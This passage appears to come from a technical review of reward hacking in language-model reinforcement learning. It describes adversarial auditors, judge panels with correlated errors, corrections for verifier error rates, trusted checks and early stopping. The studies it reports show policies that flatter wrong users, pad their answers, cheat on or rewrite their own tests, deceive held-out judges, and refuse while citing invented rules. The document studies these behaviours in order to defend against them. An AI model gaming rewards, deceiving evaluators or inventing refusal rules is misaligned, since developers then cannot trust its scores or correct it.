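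The patching experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows why a single patch may achieve little. Blocking the most readily accepted pattern made no difference in two runs because the policy was exploiting another one. Blocking the pattern the policy did exploit delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, and the policy then exploited a different pattern. Developers should therefore choose patches by exposure and repeat the audit after each one.

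### Training an auditor against a hacker

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) automate the search for exploits by training two models, a hacker and an auditor, against a fixed scalar reward model. The hacker, a language model, learns to write answers that get high rewards but that the auditor doesn't flag. The auditor, a small network, uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $a$ that an answer is genuine.

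The auditor learns from good answers in the preference data and from suspicious answers by the hacker. An answer is suspicious if it scores higher than the human-preferred answer and its activations differ from those of the rejected answer in an unusual direction. The researchers then freeze the auditor and train a fresh policy with the reward

$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \times a^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the severity of the penalty. In one test, genuine answers had an average reward of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the reward model could hardly tell them apart. The auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, answers with these average values would get rewards of about 0.72 and 0.04.

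The study tested three kinds of exploit: agreeing with a user who is wrong, writing overlong answers, and cheating on programming tests. It also compared auditing with other defences. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Gives in to a wrong user (%) | Average length (tokens) | Cheats on tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| No defence | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
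| KL penalty | 53.8 | 261 | 43.7 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 219 | 40.6 |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

The auditor did best on all three and kept nearly all the helpfulness gained by training without a defence. The retrained reward model also used the hacker's answers, so the auditor's advantage over it must come from how the auditor uses them. However, cheating on tests was still almost five times as common as before training.

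An auditor trained on one kind of exploit can miss others. Auditors trained on flattery detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa. But auditors trained on either did only slightly better than chance on code cheating, as did auditors trained on code cheating when tested on the other two. The method also needs the reward model's activations, so it can't work with a judge that a company offers only as a paid service. The experiments used scalar reward models, and it is untested whether a generative judge's activations would work as well.

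The policy's own activations can also help correct drift. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy learned to rewrite its own tests. Reducing the advantage of answers whose activations resembled a known shortcut lowered the cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. The true success rate rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, so the policy still solved few of the problems.

### Why nine judges may count as two

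Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and the majority label counted as correct.

On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula given earlier, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

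The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but with independent errors the expected number is less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

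A better voting formula doesn't fix the panel's shared errors. The methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when they could use the correct labels. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, since a third of the questions came from those people disagreed on most. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on RewardBench, where the task is to compare chatbot answers.

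Kohli didn't train a policy on the panel's verdicts. Averaging reward models did reduce hacking in the auditing experiment, so extra judges have some value as a reward. A panel gives the least protection against a trick that works on all its members, and training a policy on the panel's average score strongly rewards finding such a trick.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, a simple formula can correct for them on average:

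$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{J}$$

The MATH-500 verifier described earlier had a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ of 0.336 and a Youden's index $J$ of 0.502. The correction changes its reward of 1 to 1.32 and its reward of 0 to −0.67, so that good answers earn 1 on average and bad ones earn 0. It also magnifies noise. At $J = 0.1$, the gap between the rewards for an accepted and a rejected answer would be 10. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction's effect, so the developer has to apply the correction after normalisation.

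Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on maths by correcting for error rates measured on labelled examples. A related method corrects only for correct answers that a rule checker rejects. It estimates their number by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small language model. This method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

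Neither method has been tested against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Both will probably fail in that case, because the correction relies on an error rate that the policy is changing. The second method also failed when the reference answers contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates.

### Occasional trusted checks

A developer who can't run a trusted checker at every step can run one at some of them. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments by alternating between the faulty checker and a perfect one. Where the fault had made accuracy level off early, a perfect check every 10 steps was enough for training to recover, although recovery took longer than with a perfect checker throughout. Where the fault had made accuracy collapse, a perfect check every 10 steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing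 it required one every 2 steps.

In most cases the policy kept the trigger but also learned to do the sum correctly. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the steps it scored gave no learning signal and the policy learned only from the trusted steps.

The cost of judging depends heavily on how often the trusted judge is needed. If the trusted judge costs 20 times as much as the ordinary one, using it every 10 steps makes judging 2.9 times as expensive, and using it every 2 steps makes it 10.5 times as expensive.

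### Stopping early

The simplest correction is to keep the checkpoint from before the decline. In the science experiment by Yang and colleagues, ordinary training peaked at 67.5 on the held-out judge's scale. Stopping there would have been much better than continuing with Rubric Dropout, which averaged 57.4 late in training. Dropout is more useful when the developer can't identify the peak precisely, because it reduces how much the score falls if training stops late.

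The scores used to choose a checkpoint shouldn't also serve as the final evaluation. Yu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best average on their 15 benchmarks, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. They selected checkpoints this way for both methods they compared, so this affects the absolute scores more than the difference between the methods.

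### If the held-out judge can be fooled

Early stopping fails if the policy also learns to deceive the held-out judge, as the policy in the reasoning-judge study did with the gold-standard judge. The held-out score then keeps rising, so the developer selects the most deceptive checkpoint. Using the same judge for trusted checks would reward the deception directly. Gupta and Joshi list protecting the trusted judge as an open problem.

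Some checks don't depend on any judge's opinion of quality. Programs can run code, compare extracted numbers and count refusals. An agent like RHDA can report that the policy has started to cite rules in most of its answers. The agent is also a language model and may accept a false explanation for the change, but a person could still see the change in frequency. Before training, a developer can also search for answers that both judges overrate and show them to people, much as ReQueST does with imagined behaviour.

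People can find a common trick by reading a few dozen answers. If 5% of the policy's answers contain it, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. They may find it sooner by reading the highest-scoring answers, because a successful trick should be more common there. They still have to recognise the problem. A refusal that cites an invented rule is easy to spot, but a plausible false medical claim is hard to spot, so an expert needs to check such claims against an outside source.
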